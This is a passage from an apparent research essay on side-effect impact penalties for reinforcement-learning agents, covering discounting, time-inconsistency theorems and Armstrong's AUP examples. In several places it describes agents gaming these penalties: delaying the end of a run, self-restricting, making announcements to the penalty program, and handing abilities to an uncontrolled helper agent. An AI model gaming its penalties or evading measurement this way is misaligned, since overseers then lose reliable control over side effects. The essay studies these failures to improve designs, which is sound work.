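Krakovna and colleagues avoid this in their 2020 design by giving the last state more weight. The agent's ability to do future tasks counts with weight 1−γ at each step while the run continues and with weight 1 when it ends. If a lasting loss of 1 begins at step k and the run ends at step T, the total is

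$$\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\gamma^t(1-\gamma) + \gamma^T = \gamma^k$$

The total penalty no longer depends on T, so the agent can't reduce it by changing when it finishes. The total equals that of a single penalty with a fading rollout, but the agent can still lower it by repairing the damage. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a vase that breaks at step 10 and stays broken is 0.90. If the agent mends the vase at step 20, the total is 0.09.

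Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, go further. They prove that the size of their distance-impact penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty of this type. Write $d_t$ for the distance between the actual world and the baseline world at step t. The penalty at each step is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, and when the agent adds these up, the intermediate distances cancel:

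$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

The two worlds are the same at the start, so $d_0$ is 0 and only $\gamma^T d_T$ remains. In effect, the agent receives a penalty for causing damage and a refund for repairing it. Griffin and colleagues found that penalties of this kind prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while letting agents finish their tasks. The method also works with learning algorithms that have no model of the environment.

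An agent with this penalty would close the door, because the penalty depends on whether the vase is whole when the agent reaches the shop. But the agent is not penalized for damage it repairs before the run ends, however much harm that damage did in the meantime. If the penalty is measured against the inaction baseline, the agent also has a reason to put the rescued vase back before the end.

The factor $\gamma^T$ also makes the penalty shrink as the run gets longer. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a broken vase is 0.82 if the run ends at step 20 and 0.13 if it ends at step 200. An agent that has already collected its reward therefore gains by dragging out the run, whereas a constant penalty encourages it to hurry. In a run that never ends, the agent gets back 1−γ at every step after the breakage, which eventually cancels the original penalty. The design therefore suits only tasks with a definite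 end.

### A slower discount for the penalty

Many of the earlier arguments imply that the designer should discount the task and its side effects differently. One simple way to do this is to give the penalty its own discount factor. Fedus and colleagues mention several earlier agents that discount different parts of their reward at different rates.

The trouble is that such an agent can change its mind without learning anything new. Suppose the task has a discount factor of 0.9 and the penalty one of 0.99. At step 50, the agent will be able to take a shortcut that earns 10 and has a penalty of 1. At each earlier step, it works out whether to plan on taking it:

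| Current step | Steps until the shortcut | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.61 | refuse |
| 20 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.74 | refuse |
| 25 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.78 | refuse |
| 26 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.79 | take |
| 40 | 10 | 3.49 | 0.90 | take |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 1 | take |

The agent spends 25 steps planning to refuse the shortcut and then takes it. If it could foresee this at step 0, it would give up as much as 0.55 to have a wall across the shortcut, though building the wall may also be a side effect. At step 50, it would give up as much as 9 to remove the wall.

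If the reward and the penalty shared a single discount factor, the agent would plan to take the shortcut from the start, because the two arrive together. At step 0, the agent therefore refuses because the task reward at step 50 matters so little to it, not because it has any special concern about the side effect.

If the penalty had the lower factor, the reversal would go the other way. The agent could start a job while its damage was far off and heavily discounted, then refuse to finish when the damage was near. Abandoning a half-built power plant, for example, could be worse than either finishing it or never starting it.

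One remedy is to fix the weights at the start of the run. At step 50, the agent would still multiply the reward by $0.9^{50}$ and the penalty by $0.99^{50}$, as it did at step 0, and so would refuse the shortcut as planned. Dividing both by $0.9^t$ shows what this means for an agent at step t:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0\left(\frac{0.99}{0.9}\right)^{t} = \lambda_0 \times 1.1^t$$

The penalty weight grows by 10% at every step. If λ₀ is 1, the weight is 2.6 at step 10, 117 at step 50 and about 190 million at step 200. The agent would take a shortcut at step 24 but refuse the same one at step 25. By step 200, it would refuse almost any task that caused even minor damage. Two identical agents in the same room would behave differently if one had started earlier, and restarting an agent would make it less careful.

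Another remedy is to bring back the single penalty in advance. The designer can put the slow discount inside the rollout and discount everything the agent receives at the task's rate. With a rollout discount of 0.99, the agent receives the same penalty of 6.7 as before, but now as soon as it buries the drum. The penalty for the hot wash is 1. This comparison is the same on any date and for any task discount, so the plan doesn't reverse. If the rollout also used 0.9, the penalty for burying the drum would be practically zero.

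A designer can therefore discount distant harm more slowly than the task without making the agent inconsistent, as long as the agent receives the penalty when it acts. But with this design, the agent also leaves the door open. A continuing penalty gives the agent a reason to repair damage, but the designer can combine it with a slower discount only by accepting a penalty weight that changes with the date.

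### What the theorems say

According to Fedus and colleagues, Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent sliding discount function. "Sliding" means that an effect's weight depends only on how far it is from the present. They illustrate time-inconsistent preferences with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today, but if the choice were between day 365 and day 366, many would wait the extra day for the larger sum.

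The falling discount rates that follow from an unknown hazard needn't cause these reversals if the agent learns from having survived. Under the exponential distribution of hazards described earlier, an agent that starts with an average hazard of 5% per step should lower its estimate to about 0.45% after 200 steps. Its later choices then match its original plan. Similarly, someone who has seen the stranger's offer stand for a year has good reason to trust it for one more day. The inconsistency appears only if the agent goes back to 5% at every step.

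Strotz's result concerns a single discount function. In the shortcut example both discounts are exponential, and the inconsistency comes from adding them. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994) studies sums of this kind. It shows that in some problems no stationary rule, meaning one that depends only on the current state, comes close to the best possible total, even with finitely many states and actions and even if the rule can choose at random. When the states and actions are finite, there is always a best rule that depends on the state and the date, and that stops depending on the date after some step N.

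In *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, Carmon and Shwartz (2008) add the current time step to the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a single discount factor. They also show that after step N, the agent chooses only among the actions that are best for the part with the slowest discount, and uses the other parts to break ties.

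Side effects therefore eventually take absolute priority over the task for an agent with a slower discount on its penalty. Suppose any avoidable mistake about side effects adds at least 0.01 to the penalty, and the best and worst task totals differ by at most 100. The penalty is certain to dominate once 1.1ⁿ exceeds 10,000, so N is at most 97. If the smallest mistake adds only 0.0001, this limit rises to 145. An agent that works for thousands of steps would prioritize avoiding side effects in nearly all of them, and do its task only where that made no difference to the penalty.

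A designer might prefer to limit total side effects instead of subtracting them from the reward. The limit can have its own discount factor, and *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) proves a similar result for this case. If any rule satisfies the limits, there is a best rule that stops changing after some step. Before that step, the rule may have to choose between actions at random, but this adds no more extra actions in total than there are limits.

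Replacing the penalty's discount with a long-run average can be worse, because a best plan may not exist when one part of the objective is a discounted total and the other is an average, as Feinberg and Shwartz point out in *Mixed Criteria*. For example, suppose a noisy machine earns 1 per step, discounted at 0.9, and its penalty is the long-run average of the noise, which is 1 if the machine runs forever and 0 if it is ever switched off. Running it forever scores 10 minus 1, or 9, while switching it off after 22 steps scores 9.02. Each further step before switching it off adds a little more, so no stopping time is best, yet never stopping is worse than stopping after 22 steps.

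### Combining objectives with different time preferences

The problem goes beyond the choice of a formula. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) sets out conditions that any reasonable way of combining objectives should meet. The combined preferences should follow the standard rules for choice under uncertainty, be time-consistent, and be indifferent between two plans whenever every separate objective is. The method should also work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence.

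Pitis proves that no method can do all this if the objectives may have different discount factors and the combined preference depends only on the current state. The first and third conditions imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. Time consistency implies that the combined value has a discount factor of its own, $\gamma_\Sigma$. Working out the value of the next step in both ways gives

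$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

Neither weight is zero, so both discount factors have to equal $\gamma_\Sigma$, and therefore each other.

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Working forever has a value of 3.00. Playing today and working from tomorrow has a value of 3.20, and playing for two days first has 3.18, so the best plan is to play for exactly one day. The next day, the agent faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which has a value of only 1.00. An agent that had to choose between its task and cleaning up after itself could put off the cleaning in the same way.

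The agent can keep its plans consistent by letting the weights depend on what has happened. After each step, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. For the shortcut, this rule gives the growing penalty weight of 1.1ᵗ.

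Pitis doesn't treat full consistency as an ideal, because the preferences of the first moment then decide everything that follows. If the objectives belong to different generations, later people would have to follow their ancestors' weights. One compromise Pitis offers is to reset the weights every N steps. With a reset every 50 steps, the agent would refuse the shortcut at step 49, when the penalty weight is 107, and take it at step 50, when the weight is back to 1. If the agent could wait at step 49, it would do so and take the shortcut one step later.

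The other compromise avoids this by letting old weights fade. At each step, the new weight is η times the weight that consistency requires plus 1−η times the original weight. In Pitis's examples, a high η preserves almost all the value for the first decision-maker while letting later preferences take over. But the result depends on $\gamma_\Sigma$, which Pitis leaves open as an ethical question. For the discount factors in the shortcut example and η = 0.9, the penalty's weight relative to the task settles at 10 if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9, and at 1.8 if it is 0.99.

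The impossibility disappears if all the objectives share one discount factor. This favors representing uncertainty with probabilities and using a single discount factor very close to 1 for every objective, if the agent can still learn its task that way.

### When an agent limits its own options

Even with one discount factor, some penalties make an agent want to restrict its later choices. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020) shows this for AUP with a robot on a grid. The robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, so the robot receives a penalty whenever a move changes how soon it could get there. It can go straight to the blue button in 8 steps, passing near the red one, or take a detour of 46 steps.

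Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, blocking its own ability to move south for some time. This lowers its total penalty. For example, let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and ignore the scaling of the penalty and the discount on later penalties. If the direct route brings the robot from 7 squares away from the red button to 3, then back to 7, the penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or 0.50. If the robot first blocks southward moves for 14 steps, the soonest it can press the red button is step 15, after waiting on the square above it. The block has a one-time penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or 0.27. The robot can then walk to the blue button without further penalty, because its moves no longer affect how soon it could press the red one.

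This differs from the wall across the shortcut, where the agent wanted to stop itself from doing something it would later choose to do. The robot never intended to press the red button. It restricts only what it could do, because its penalty depends on that. The starting-state and inaction baselines give it a similar incentive. In both baselines, the robot stays seven squares from the red button, so it gains by making sure it can't get there in fewer than seven steps.

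In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traces the inconsistency to the deviation measure. AUP calculates how well the agent could pursue each goal if it acted as well as possible, so the result changes when the agent's possible actions change. Relative reachability shares this feature because it assumes that the agent takes the quickest route. The stepwise baseline starts afresh at every step, but it doesn't cause inconsistency on its own because its penalty depends only on the previous and current states, as many ordinary rewards do.

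Armstrong adds that the distinction is partly a matter of description. One could keep the move south on the robot's list of actions and say that the robot is now in a state where moving south has no effect. Its preferences are then formally consistent, though it still blocks itself.

Readers disagreed about how much this matters. In reply to Armstrong's first post, one reader said that self-restriction can be good, since an agent might accept narrow, specialized abilities instead of general power. In reply to the second, a reader argued that it depends on who calculates the penalty. If a separate program does so as if the agent were unrestricted, the agent gains nothing by blocking a move. If the program takes the agent's restrictions into account, the agent could announce that it will never do anything with more than the minimum penalty, and the program would stop penalizing it if it treated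 the announcement as true.

An agent could also get around such a penalty by building a second agent. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP and relative reachability measure what the original agent can do. If the penalty is for gaining abilities, the agent can give those abilities to a helper it doesn't control, and its own score hardly changes. A measure of the harm itself, such as the amount of solvent in the groundwater, doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the same result regardless of which agent buried the drum or what either agent can still do.
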